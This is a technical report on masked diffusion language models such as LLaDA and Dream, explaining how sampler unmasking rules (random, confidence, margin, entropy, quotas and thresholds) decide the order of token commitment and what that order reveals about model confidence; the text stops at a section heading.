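# Confidence-based unmasking rules in diffusion language models, and what the order of commitment reveals

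## What does a masked diffusion sampler decide, and what record does it leave?

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over many steps, in almost any order and often several at once. Most language models are instead autoregressive, which means they produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right, and each token depends on the ones before it. The word "diffusion" comes from image generators that learn to undo the gradual addition of noise. In text, the noise is masking, which replaces tokens with a special mask symbol.

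The best-known open model of this kind is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). Another is Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers started from an autoregressive one. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) reports that models of this kind have since reached 100 billion parameters.

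Left-to-right models generate text in a fixed order, but masked diffusion models need a procedure separate from the network, the sampler, to choose which blanks to fill at each step. These choices leave a record of when each piece of text was fixed. Whether that record shows what the model was sure of depends on how the network and the sampler divide the work.

### Training by masking

To make a training example, the developers of LLaDA take a text $x_0$ of $L$ tokens, draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and mask each token independently with probability $t$. The network receives the damaged text $x_t$ and predicts the hidden tokens. Training minimises

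$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)}\right].$$

Here $H$ is the set of hidden positions, $p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true token at position $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, values of $t$ and random masks. The factor $1/t$ compensates for the small number of hidden tokens in lightly masked texts. At $t=0.1$, about one token in ten is hidden, and the loss on each is multiplied by ten. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering it raises a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to real text.

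Because $t$ varies over its whole range, the network is trained on every pattern of masks. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the loss as a weighted sum over all possible sets of masked positions. A six-token text has 63 such sets, while an autoregressive model would learn only six prediction problems from the same text. This breadth makes free ordering possible, because whichever positions the sampler has filled, the network has been trained on the pattern of masks that remains.

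LLaDA's network also doesn't take the timestep or the history of earlier steps as input. Two partly unmasked texts with the same visible tokens therefore get the same predictions, whatever order those tokens were unmasked in. Order can affect the result only through which tokens are visible at each step.

### The network and the sampler

Generation begins with the prompt and a canvas, which is a row of masked output positions. The user fixes the canvas's length in advance, and the model fills positions it does not need with a token that marks the end of the text (EOS). One forward pass, or run of the network, gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position.

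The sampler takes over from there. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, break its work into three moves. It proposes a token at every masked position, gives each position a score, and then writes the proposals into the canvas at the positions it selects. Everything else stays masked and goes into the next forward pass. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, put the division of labour into one formula. If $\sigma_t$ is the set of positions filled at step $t$ (now a step number, no longer a masking probability), the probability of producing text $x$ in the order $\sigma$ is

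$$p_\theta(x,\sigma)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\;\pi(\sigma_t\mid x^{\sigma_{<t}})\;\prod_{\ell\in\sigma_t}p_\theta(x^\ell\mid x^{\sigma_{<t}}).$$

The sampler's factor $\pi$ determines how positions are chosen, and the network's factor $p_\theta$ determines how tokens are chosen for them, given the tokens $x^{\sigma_{<t}}$ already visible. One trained network thus yields a different distribution over texts for each $\pi$. The two factors are not fully separate, because $\pi$ may use the network's predictions. For example, when a sampler fills the most confident positions first, where confidence is the probability the network gives to the proposed token, the order depends on both the network and the selection rule.

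The sampler's settings further limit its choice at each step to an eligible set of masked positions. Many samplers divide the canvas into blocks of neighbouring positions and complete the blocks from left to right, filling the positions within each block in any order. An unmasking schedule sets how many positions to fill at each step. In one set of tests, Nie and colleagues filled a canvas of 512 positions in 256 steps, or two positions per step, using blocks of 32 positions.

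*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's commitment as the first step after which it stays unmasked. The commitment order is the order in which positions reach that point. The decision trace is a fuller log that includes the tokens and their probabilities at each step.

### A six-token generation

Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 × 4 + 2?" and the canvas has six positions. The sampler fills the two most confident positions at each step, always with the most likely token, and all masked positions are eligible. With probabilities invented for the purpose, the trace might look like this:

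| Step | Canvas before the step | Proposals (confidence) | Committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | _ _ _ _ _ _ | 12 (0.62), plus (0.55), 2 (0.58), is (0.36), 14 (0.81), full stop (0.93) | position 5: 14; position 6: full stop |
| 2 | _ _ _ _ 14 . | 12 (0.74), plus (0.80), 2 (0.88), is (0.44) | position 2: plus; position 3: 2 |
| 3 | _ plus 2 _ 14 . | 12 (0.99), makes (0.52) | position 1: 12; position 4: makes |

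The sampler committed the result, "14", at the first step and fitted the calculation around it, though the finished text, "12 plus 2 makes 14.", reads as if the calculation came first. At the fourth position, the leading proposal was "is" for two steps. The sampler discarded it both times, so a log of commitments alone would show only "makes". The sampler committed "makes" at a confidence of 0.52 because the last step had to fill two positions and only two were left.

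If the same network runs with blocks of two positions, only positions 1 and 2 are eligible at step 1. The sampler therefore commits "12" and "plus", even though the forward pass is identical and "14" still has a confidence of 0.81. It fills positions 3 and 4 at step 2 and commits "14" last. The finished sentence may well be the same.

The order matters to anyone who oversees such a model because the displayed text need not show what the sampler fixed first. Yeom and colleagues point out that an answer printed at the end can become permanent before the rationale printed ahead of it, so a reader who assumes the printed reasoning led to the answer may have the sequence backwards.

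How much the trace adds to the finished text depends on the rule. Turok and colleagues consider samplers that choose positions deterministically from the visible tokens, a class in which they include the usual samplers for LLaDA, Dream and several newer models. For these samplers, one can rebuild the order from the finished text by starting with a fully masked sequence, running the network, applying the rule, filling the selected positions with the actual tokens, and repeating. The text, the network's weights and the settings therefore determine the trace, and keeping it only saves recomputing it. If the sampler chooses positions at random, or its rule depends on randomly drawn tokens that it later discards, the order is lost unless somebody logs it.

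Yeom and colleagues note that a complete log records when tokens became visible, but not the order of the computations inside the network.

### What LLaDA calls remasking

In LLaDA's default procedure, which Nie and colleagues call "low-confidence remasking", the network predicts all masked positions at each step. The sampler provisionally fills in every prediction, then masks the least confident of these new predictions again, as many as the schedule requires. "Remasked" positions are therefore those the sampler leaves masked at that step. The term often misleads people who see the traces first, because it wrongly suggests that the sampler goes back over its text and erases the doubtful parts. In the table above, four positions would be called "remasked" at step 1, although none of them had ever held a token at the end of a step.

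The equations leave no doubt on this. In LLaDA's reverse process a token that is already visible stays as it is with probability 1, and the pseudocode for the low-confidence variant assigns visible tokens a confidence of exactly 1 so that they do not compete for erasure. (The same pseudocode contains a slip that can confuse a careful reader: it computes the number of tokens that should be visible after the step, then masks that many positions instead of leaving that many visible.)

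In an example from LLaDA's developers, the model answers a word problem about a runner, and the final result, 72, appears in the output before the intermediate step 12 × 4 = 48. The README for the code of *Large Language Diffusion Models* explains that the network had already predicted the reasoning, but the remasking step had hidden it again. It also says that this run used random remasking, which chooses the positions to keep by chance. The early appearance of 72 therefore doesn't show that the model was especially confident in it.

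*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unmasking, which turns a mask into a token, from remasking, which turns a token into a mask. From here on, "remasking" has only this second meaning. Committed tokens are permanent in LLaDA's original sampler, but some other samplers, such as ReMDM, can remask them. LLaDA2.1, a later model, can replace committed tokens directly, as *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) describes.

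### Why order would not matter for a perfect model

Suppose the network's distributions were exactly right for every pattern of visible tokens. Then the chain rule of probability would make the order irrelevant to the distribution of finished texts, provided the sampler filled one position at a time. For any order $\sigma$,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p\left(x^{\sigma(i)}\mid x^{\sigma(1)},\dots,x^{\sigma(i-1)}\right).$$

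Take a language with three two-word texts: "hot tea" with probability 0.5, "iced tea" with 0.3 and "hot soup" with 0.2. A sampler that fills the first word first draws "hot" with probability 0.7 and then "tea" with 5/7, so it produces "hot tea" with probability 0.5. Filling the second word first gives "tea" with 0.8 and then "hot" with 5/8, which is also 0.5. *Demystifying MaskGIT Sampler and Beyond* (Hayakawa, Takida and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order can also depend on the tokens already visible without changing the distribution of texts, as long as the sampler chooses each position before it draws the token.

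If the sampler fills both words at once, it draws each from its own distribution without regard to the other, so "iced soup", which does not exist in the language, comes out with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, split a bound on a sampler's error into two parts. Model error comes from errors in the network's distributions, and joint dependence error comes from drawing related tokens as if they were independent. The order of unmasking affects both, because it determines which prediction problems the network must solve and which tokens are filled in together.

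Che and colleagues add two conditions. The temperature, which sharpens or flattens the network's distributions before the sampler draws from them, must be 1, which leaves them unchanged. The choice of position must also not depend on which token is drawn. LLaDA's default rule violates this second condition whenever it draws tokens at random, because it first draws a token at every position and then keeps the positions whose drawn tokens are most probable. Che and colleagues call this peeking.

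In the drinks example, suppose the network is perfect, the temperature is 1, and the sampler keeps one token per step. Whenever it draws "soup" for the second position, at 0.2, it keeps the first position's token instead, because both "hot" at 0.7 and "iced" at 0.3 have higher probability. "Soup" can therefore enter only at the second step, after "hot". But "hot" goes in first only when the opening draw is "hot" and "soup" together, which happens 14% of the time, and the fresh draw for the second position then gives "soup" with probability 2/7. The sampler alone thus reduces the probability of "hot soup" from 0.20 to 0.04.

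Under those conditions, order affects the output only because real models are imperfect or because samplers fill several positions at once, both of which are normal. On Sudoku puzzles, Kim and colleagues raised a model's accuracy from under 7% to almost 90% by changing only how the sampler chose positions. If a perfect model filled one position at a time, the chain rule would keep the order from affecting the output. Different rules would still leave different traces, however, so the order could still be informative to an overseer.

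### Two checks on a commitment order

We can test whether the order of commitment reflects the model or the sampler's settings by varying one while holding the other fixed. This report uses two such checks throughout, which are its own criteria rather than established tests from the literature.

The uncertainty check tests whether the order changes when the model's uncertainty changes but the settings stay fixed. It does in the arithmetic example. If a harder sum lowered the model's confidence in the result at step 1 from 0.81 to 0.40 and the other values stayed the same, the sampler would commit position 1 instead of the result. A random order fails the check, and so does any order that depends only on position. Bansal, Cho and colleagues (2026) illustrate a position-only order in *Walk fast but be careful* with the sentence "The small cat sat on the mat." Their sampler fills the middle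 word "sat" first, then "small" and "the" at the midpoints of the two remaining gaps, then everything else. It would fill any seven tokens in the same order, regardless of the model's confidence in each.

The settings check tests whether the order stays the same when the model and prompt are fixed but settings change, such as block length or the number of positions per step. The arithmetic example fails this check badly because using blocks of two moved "14" from the first step to the last. An order that passes the uncertainty check but fails this one can still be informative about the model, but only if the reader knows the settings and compares positions that were eligible at the same time.

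A rule that ranks positions by confidence passes the uncertainty check almost automatically if confidence is also the measure of uncertainty. A fair test needs a measure that the ranking doesn't use, such as how difficult the question is or how often repeated runs disagree about the token.

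## How do the random, confidence, margin and entropy rules choose positions?

An unmasking rule reduces the distribution at each masked position to a single score, and the sampler fills the eligible positions that have the best scores. A separate setting determines how many it fills. Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the network gives to token $v$ at position $i$, $\hat x_i$ is the token proposed there, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at that position.

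| Rule | Score of position $i$ | Goes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | $u_i$, a random number between 0 and 1 | highest |
| Confidence | $p_i(\hat x_i)$ | highest |
| Margin | $p_i^{(1)}-p_i^{(2)}$ | highest |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v p_i(v)\ln p_i(v)$ | lowest |

The confidence, margin and entropy scores are all computed from the same distribution, and they often give much the same order. But they can also each rank a different position as the least certain.

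### Mask-Predict and MaskGIT

*Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used confidence ranking for machine translation before today's masked diffusion language models existed. Its network first fills a blank translation in a single pass, with the most likely word at every position. The decoder then masks the words with the lowest probabilities, the network predicts those again from the words still visible, and the cycle repeats. For a translation of $N$ tokens and $T$ rounds, the decoder masks $N(T-t)/T$ tokens at round $t$, so with ten rounds it masks 90% of the text after the first pass, then 80%, and so on.

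In one Mask-Predict example, a German sentence about the withdrawal of French combat troops, the first pass produced the repetition "completed completed". The decoder kept only "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, and the network predicted the other eight tokens again. In the last round the decoder masked four tokens, including two from the first pass that had stayed visible through the middle round. Mask-Predict therefore sometimes predicts tokens again after keeping them, which LLaDA's original sampler never does.

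The method chooses which words to revisit using probabilities that can be out of date. Each visible token keeps the probability it had when the network predicted it, even after the words around it have changed. A token from the first pass, predicted with no other words in view, is thus compared with tokens predicted when most of the sentence was visible. Ghazvininejad and colleagues knew this and tried updating the scores or letting them decay, but kept the simple version because it worked well. They also observed that early predictions often get masked later because the network made them with less information. A token can therefore be masked again even when the network would now give it a high probability, so remasking in a trace isn't a reliable sign of current uncertainty.

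*MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to images, represented as grids of tokens, with two changes that affect the trace. First, its decoder samples a token from each masked position's distribution instead of taking the most likely one, and uses the sampled token's probability as the confidence. Second, it gives every visible token a confidence of exactly 1, so no visible token is masked again. LLaDA's low-confidence option uses the same constant, and Nie and colleagues credit MaskGIT for the approach.

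### The noise in MaskGIT's ranking

MaskGIT doesn't simply keep the most confident tokens, although most descriptions of it leave that impression. One sentence in the paper mentions that the decoder chooses positions with some randomness, under "temperature annealing", to make the images more diverse. It promises a discussion of the effect in a later part of the paper, but that part covers only the schedule and the number of steps. The formula is in the official code, and Hayakawa and colleagues write it out:

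$$\text{score}_i=\log p_i(x_i)+\alpha\,\xi_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the drawn token and $\xi_i$ is noise drawn separately for each position from the standard Gumbel distribution. The factor $\alpha$, also called a temperature, sets the strength of the noise. It affects the choice of positions, not the token distributions. Hayakawa and colleagues give typical values of 1 to 10, usually with a schedule that changes $\alpha$ from step to step.

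In the default configuration that *Plug-and-Play Context Feature Reuse for Efficient Masked Generation* (2025) describes for a pretrained MaskGIT, $\alpha$ starts at 4.5 and falls linearly. *Tell What You Hear From What You See* (2024), which applies the same kind of decoder to audio, spells out the fade as $\tau_0(1-t/T)$, the starting value times the fraction of steps still to go. (It divides the log-probability by this number instead of multiplying the noise by it, which gives the same ranking.)

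Gumbel noise is convenient because the odds have a closed form. The chance that the sampler ranks a position first is proportional to $p_i(x_i)^{1/\alpha}$. Suppose only two positions are left in the running and their drawn tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Without noise the 0.9 token always wins. With noise its odds are $3^{1/\alpha}$ to 1:

| Point in the generation | $\alpha$ | Chance that the 0.9 token goes first |
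| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4.5 | 56% |
| Halfway | 2.25 | 62% |
| Nine tenths through | 0.45 | 92% |
| End | 0 | 100% |

At the start of sampling, the choice between two positions is close to random even when the model's confidence in one is three times its confidence in the other. The early steps of a MaskGIT trace therefore carry little information about which positions had high confidence, and the late steps carry much more. This is a problem for an overseer, who will usually care most about what the sampler fixed first. The solution is to log the probabilities before the sampler adds the noise, because they can't be recovered from the order alone.

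Adding noise gives less confident predictions a better chance of being kept. Chang and colleagues found that, with their preferred schedule, image quality peaked at 8 to 12 steps and then fell, and they suspected that long runs give such predictions too little chance. The analysis by Hayakawa and colleagues supports this suspicion. When masked positions far outnumber the ones that the sampler fills, the tokens it keeps roughly follow the network's distribution raised to the power $1+1/\alpha$ and rescaled to sum to 1. A position split 60/40 between two tokens then becomes 62/38 at $\alpha=4.5$ and 69/31 at $\alpha=1$. Using the drawn tokens to choose positions therefore unintentionally sharpens the distributions, and the effect grows as the noise decreases.

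In their experiments, this sharpening accounted for most of MaskGIT's performance, and they could largely reproduce its results without its choice of positions, even though MaskGIT is known for its ordering. This is a reason not to assume that the order is meaningful because the output is good.

### The options in LLaDA and Dream

Nie and colleagues say that in principle the sampler should choose positions purely at random, which would mirror the random masking in training. When it moves from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$, each masked position stays masked with probability $s/t$, whatever the network predicts for it.

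*UnMaskFork* (Misaki and Akiba, 2026) formally defines the options in LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA's random option draws a uniform random score for each eligible position and fills the $k$ positions with the highest scores, so the number filled is fixed. Dream's "origin" option fills each position independently with a given probability, so the number filled varies around its target. Dream's entropy option fills the $k$ masked positions with the lowest entropy.

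Few people use the random options when they want good output. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Nie and colleagues measured 52.3% accuracy for LLaDA's base model with random selection and 64.7% with the confidence rule. Misaki and Akiba let each configuration attempt LiveCodeBench programming problems repeatedly, with the same limit on forward passes. LLaDA solved 2% with random selection and 13% with the confidence rule, while Dream-Coder, a version of Dream for code, solved 12% with "origin" and 18% with entropy.

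Kim and colleagues introduced the margin rule, which gave them a large gain on Sudoku. Sudoku suits the rule well. Suppose one cell has two possible digits, each with probability 0.50, while another has one digit at 0.46 and small probabilities for the rest. The confidence rule fills the first cell, guessing between two equally likely digits, and a wrong guess can ruin the whole grid. The margin rule gives that cell a score of zero and leaves it until neighbouring cells rule out one of the digits.

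Evidence from larger models doesn't support margin as the better rule overall. In *Where-to-Unmask*, Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on each of four datasets and changed only how positions were ranked. Their sampler filled one position per step and always took the most likely token. The datasets included MATH, a set of competition problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

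| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | Sudoku | StrategyQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, random | 20.0 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 50.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| LLaDA, confidence | 60.0 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 63.5 |
| LLaDA, margin | 60.5 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 65.5 |
| Dream, random | 18.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 64.0 |
| Dream, left to right | 18.5 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 60.9 |
| Dream, confidence | 39.5 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 78.5 |
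| Dream, margin | 39.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 76.5 |

Margin and confidence perform similarly on GSM8K and StrategyQA. On MATH, confidence does better than margin for both models, though Dream does best with a left-to-right order that ignores its probabilities. Even on Sudoku, a task associated with margin, Dream does almost twice as well with confidence.

Asano and colleagues also tried an order that no real sampler could use, because it requires knowing the correct answer. They ranked positions by how far the probability of the correct token exceeded that of its strongest competitor. With this oracle order, the same LLaDA network reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 99.5% on Sudoku. The oracle has an unfair advantage, since it can steer the sampler away from any position where the top guess is wrong. Even so, the gap between 11% and 99.5% shows that a token with a clear lead is often wrong. When they replaced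 the oracle order in only a tenth of the steps, accuracy on most datasets fell most if those steps came early.

### One forward pass, three orders

Suppose three positions are masked and one forward pass gives these probabilities. Position A is a verb, with "is" at 0.50, "was" at 0.48 and a third word at 0.02. Position B is a surname, with one name at 0.48 and fifty-two others at 0.01 each. Position C is an adjective, with "large" at 0.46 and "big" and "huge" at 0.27 each.

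| | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | A, B, C |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.19 | B, C, A |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.78 | 2.75 | 1.06 | A, C, B |

Confidence measures the chance that the proposed token is right, assuming the network's probabilities are accurate. The positions hardly differ on this score, which does not depend on how the remaining half of the probability is distributed. Margin measures the gap in probability between the top two tokens. "Is" and "was" are almost equally probable, so A goes last, whereas no other token comes close to the leading surname at B, so B goes first. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. An entropy of $H$ nats corresponds to an even choice among $e^H$ tokens, which makes A equivalent to about 2.2 options, C to 2.9 and B to 15.6. B therefore goes last under the entropy rule, although its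 margin is by far the largest.

None of these is the correct measure of doubt. If the sampler must commit a token now, the near-tie at A is risky because a little more context could easily change which token is more likely, but a mistake there would do little harm, since it could hardly produce anything except the wrong tense. A mistake at B could put any of fifty-two wrong names into the text.

The example shows that the model isn't necessarily sure of the token it commits first. Under both the confidence and entropy rules, a sampler that fills one position would commit "is" even though "was" is only two percentage points behind. On the two checks introduced earlier, each of the three rules responds to the model's uncertainty, but changing only the rule moves A from first place to last for the same forward pass. A commitment order is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing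 which rule produced it.

The confidence, margin and entropy rules disagree less as the model becomes more confident. If only two tokens have nonzero probability, all three rules give the same ranking, since margin and entropy then depend only on the probability of the more likely token. In general, the margin is at least $2p^{(1)}-1$, so a position with a confidence of 0.95 has a margin between 0.90 and 0.95, which leaves the confidence and margin rules little room to disagree.

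The entropy rule can still disagree with the confidence and margin rules because the vocabulary is so large. LLaDA has 126,464 tokens. If a position has 0.99 on one token and the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over all the others, its entropy is 0.173 nats. A position split 0.96 to 0.04 between two tokens has an entropy of 0.168 nats, so the entropy rule would fill it first despite its lower confidence. An even spread over the whole vocabulary is an extreme case, but in language it is normal for many unlikely tokens to each have a small probability.

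### When the sampler scores the token it drew

So far the proposed token has been the most likely one, as in Nie and colleagues' printed algorithms. LLaDA's released code also lets the user set a temperature above zero, in which case the confidence rule scores randomly drawn tokens. *FEROM* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the details because its reinforcement-learning method has to average over the different orders that can lead to the same text.

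The sampler draws each token from the temperature-adjusted distribution, but ranks positions by the drawn tokens' probabilities in the original distribution. Temperature therefore affects which tokens are drawn, but not the score a given token gets. The sampler doesn't add noise as MaskGIT does, so all the randomness in the order comes from the draws.

A low-probability draw can push a position down the ranking even though its distribution hasn't changed. In the three-position example at temperature 1, the sampler draws B's leading surname 48% of the time, which gives B a score of 0.48. The other 52% of the time it draws one of the rare names, and B scores 0.01 and falls to last place, because A never scores below 0.02 and C never below 0.27. If the sampler fills two positions per step, it always chooses A and B at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it chooses A and C 52% of the time, A and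 B 47% of the time, and B and C 1% of the time.

The sampler drew an improbable name for B, gave it a low score and discarded it. A log of commitments alone would omit that draw and show only that B was filled at a later step, quite possibly with the leading surname. This makes B look harder to predict than C in the trace.

Su and colleagues give a formula for how much of this is chance. Fix the token drawn at position $i$ and call its confidence $u$. Let $c_j$ be the confidence of whatever token comes up at another eligible position $j$. When the sampler fills one position, the probability that it chooses $i$ is

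$$r_i=\prod_{j<i}\Pr(c_j<u)\;\prod_{j>i}\Pr(c_j\le u).$$

Every competitor must rank below $i$, and the probabilities multiply because the draws are independent. The inequality is strict for positions to the left of $i$ because the lower index wins a tie. If several positions are filled at once, $u$ comes from the lowest-ranked token in the chosen set, and every position outside the set must rank below that token.

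When B draws its leading surname, $u=0.48$. For B to be chosen first, A must score strictly less than 0.48 because it is to B's left. This happens only when A draws its third word, which has probability 0.02. C always scores less than 0.48, so $r_B=0.02$. B draws the surname with probability 0.48, so the chance that the surname is placed first is $0.48 \times 0.02$, or just under 1%.

If B is to the left of A and everything else stays the same, B wins the tie when A draws "was" at 0.48. This raises $r_B$ to 0.50 and the chance of the surname going first to 24%.

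I chose these numbers to force a tie. Exact ties are rare between middling probabilities but more plausible near 1, where low-precision arithmetic can round several probabilities to exactly 1. The sampler would then fill those positions from left to right, so their order would reflect only their location in the sequence.

The formula uses only outputs the network has already computed, so an overseer who has logged them can check whether a delay was surprising without running another forward pass. At temperature 1, B had a 52% chance of being left out of a step that filled two positions, so its being left out is no evidence that the model had particular trouble with B.

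### What survives in a random order

Under the random rule, the order reveals nothing about the model's confidence, because the scores $u_i$ come from a random number generator that doesn't use the network's output. If the sampler fills one position per step on a canvas of $n$ positions, each of the $n!$ possible orders has probability $1/n!$, whatever the prompt and whatever the network predicts. The observed order is therefore equally likely under every hypothesis about the model's confidence, so by Bayes' theorem it isn't evidence for one hypothesis over another. For A, B and C, each order has a one in six chance, even if a harder prompt cuts the confidence at A from 0.50 to 0.10.

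Even when a position is picked at random, the network still computes a distribution for it at that step, and the log can record it. If the generator picks B first and the sampler commits the most probable surname, the log records 0.48, the probability the model gave that surname at that step.

The random rule's log gives a fairer sample of the model's confidence than the confidence rule's log, because the confidence rule chooses positions for their high confidence. Suppose three positions have confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The confidence rule always logs 0.9 at the first step. The random rule logs each value a third of the time, so its first-step average is 0.5, the true mean. Its log therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average confidence when every position is masked, while the confidence rule's log gives an estimate that is too high.

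A token chosen early has few visible neighbours, so a low probability there may reflect missing context more than a hard word, and only readings from the same forward pass are directly comparable. The random rule also tends to produce worse text, so later readings are conditioned on the model's earlier errors. Logging the distributions at every masked position at every step, including positions the sampler passes over, removes the selection effect under any of the four rules but makes the log much larger.

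## Does the step of commitment measure confidence or only rank?

Four eligible positions might have proposed tokens with confidences of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A sampler that must fill three positions per step commits the top three, including the token at 0.20. A sampler that fills every position above 0.9, or the highest-ranked one if there are none, commits only the token at 0.35. Both samplers rank the positions identically, but they decide how many to fill in different ways, and that determines whether early commitment is evidence of confidence.

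### Quotas and unmasking schedules

A quota rule fills a fixed number of the best-ranked eligible positions. In Frković and colleagues' version, the sampler picks the $K$ masked positions with the highest total confidence, however high or low that confidence is. Four positions at 0.999, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 therefore leave the same trace as the four above. With a quota of three, the sampler fills the first three at this step and leaves the one at 0.97 for the next step only because the quota has run out.

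Under a quota, the step number is therefore a rank among the positions that were eligible at that step. A token committed earlier can have lower confidence than one committed later, because the network computes new probabilities after each commitment. In the arithmetic example, the sampler committed "14" at 0.81 in the first step and "12" at 0.99 in the last.

The quota can also change during the generation, according to an unmasking schedule. In MaskGIT, Chang and colleagues set the number of positions that remain masked after step $t$ of $T$ to

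$$n_t=\left\lceil \gamma(t/T)\,N\right\rceil ,$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0. A linear schedule uses $\gamma(r)=1-r$ and fills equal numbers at each step. A cosine schedule, usually $\gamma(r)=\cos(\pi r/2)$, fills few positions early and many late. For 64 positions and eight steps, the numbers filled are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
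| Linear | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cosine | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

If the ranking never changed, the position ranked 20th would be committed at step 3 under the linear schedule and step 5 under the cosine schedule. Chang and colleagues argue for committing few tokens at the start because the network then has to get only those few right, and can choose the ones it is most confident in. The cosine schedule worked best in their image experiments. Square-root and logarithmic schedules instead commit most positions within the first couple of steps.

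Tokens committed in the same step have no order among themselves. If eight tokens are committed together, their logged confidences identify the one that a one-at-a-time confidence rule would have committed first. The network would then have recomputed the other seven distributions, so the second choice is unknown without another forward pass. A shared step number does mean that the network predicted each of those tokens without seeing the others.

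### Thresholds

In *Fast-dLLM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the quota with a confidence threshold, 0.9 by default. Their sampler fills every position in the current block whose confidence passes the threshold. If none does, it fills the position with the highest confidence so generation can't stall.

The step number now carries information about confidence. Apart from these fallback tokens, every token was committed at the first step where it was eligible and its confidence was at least 0.9. A late commitment means that confidence was too low at every earlier eligible step. Fallback tokens are always committed alone, but so is a token that is the only one to pass the threshold at its step, so an overseer needs the logged probability to tell them apart.

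How many tokens the guarantee covers depends on the threshold. Wu and colleagues measured the average number of tokens that LLaDA committed per step on GSM8K:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per step | 7.01 | 6.17 | 5.12 | 4.24 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

A step can contain at most one fallback token, so at a threshold of 0.9 fewer than about 31% of tokens (1/3.25) were fallback tokens. At a threshold of 1.0, the sampler filled one position per step, the same as with a confidence quota of one. Nearly every token enters through the fallback at this strictest setting, so the threshold guarantees almost nothing about a token's confidence.

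Thresholds also reduce accuracy only slightly. With a canvas of 256 positions, LLaDA scored 79.3% on GSM8K with its default sampler and 79.2% with the 0.9 threshold, while its speed rose from 6.7 to 16.5 tokens per second. Quotas of two, four and eight positions per step gave lower accuracy than thresholds that filled a similar number.

The guarantee applies to each token separately, and tokens that are individually probable can form an improbable combination. Suppose "iced tea" and "hot soup" each have probability 0.35 and "hot tea" has 0.30. Then "hot" and "tea" each have a confidence of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, the sampler commits both at once and produces "hot tea", the least probable of the three. If it committed only "hot" first, "soup" would be more probable than "tea" on the next pass.

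Wu and colleagues proved when this can't happen. If $n$ tokens each have a confidence above $1-\epsilon$, and $(n+1)\epsilon\le 1$, then the top tokens together form the most probable combination. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is below $n\epsilon$, so their combination has a probability above $1-n\epsilon$, which is at least $\epsilon$. Any other combination contains a token with a probability below $\epsilon$, so its own probability is also below $\epsilon$. A threshold of 0.9 satisfies the condition for up to nine tokens per step. The proof assumes that the separate predictions come from one consistent joint distribution, which a real network only approximates.

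They turned the result into a second rule, which sorts the confidences from high to low and fills the top $n$ positions, using the largest $n$ for which $(n+1)(1-c_{(n)})<f$. Here $c_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest confidence and $f$ is a setting. With $f=1$ and confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the sampler fills three positions, since $4\times0.20=0.8$ but $5\times0.40=2$. The required confidence rises with the number of tokens committed together. With $f=1$, three tokens must each exceed 0.75, and nine must each exceed 0.9, so the number of tokens committed in a step is evidence about the lowest confidence among them.

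A threshold on average confidence offers no such protection. In *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the usual sampler run until the average margin over the whole answer passes a threshold, then fill every remaining mask at once. They measure the margin in logits, the network's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. A margin of 7.5, the starting threshold, makes the top token about 1,800 times as probable as the runner-up. The threshold falls as generation proceeds. In one version it falls linearly to zero, so halfway through it is 3.75, a ratio of about 43 to 1.

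Suppose at this point nine positions have a margin of 5 and a tenth is an exact tie. The average margin is 4.5, so the sampler commits the tied position along with the other nine. The method made instruction-tuned models 3.8 to 4 times faster with almost no loss of quality, but it can erase most of the order of commitment. If a sampler with a constant quota stops after a quarter of its steps, the remaining three quarters of the canvas get the same step number.

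### Entropy budgets

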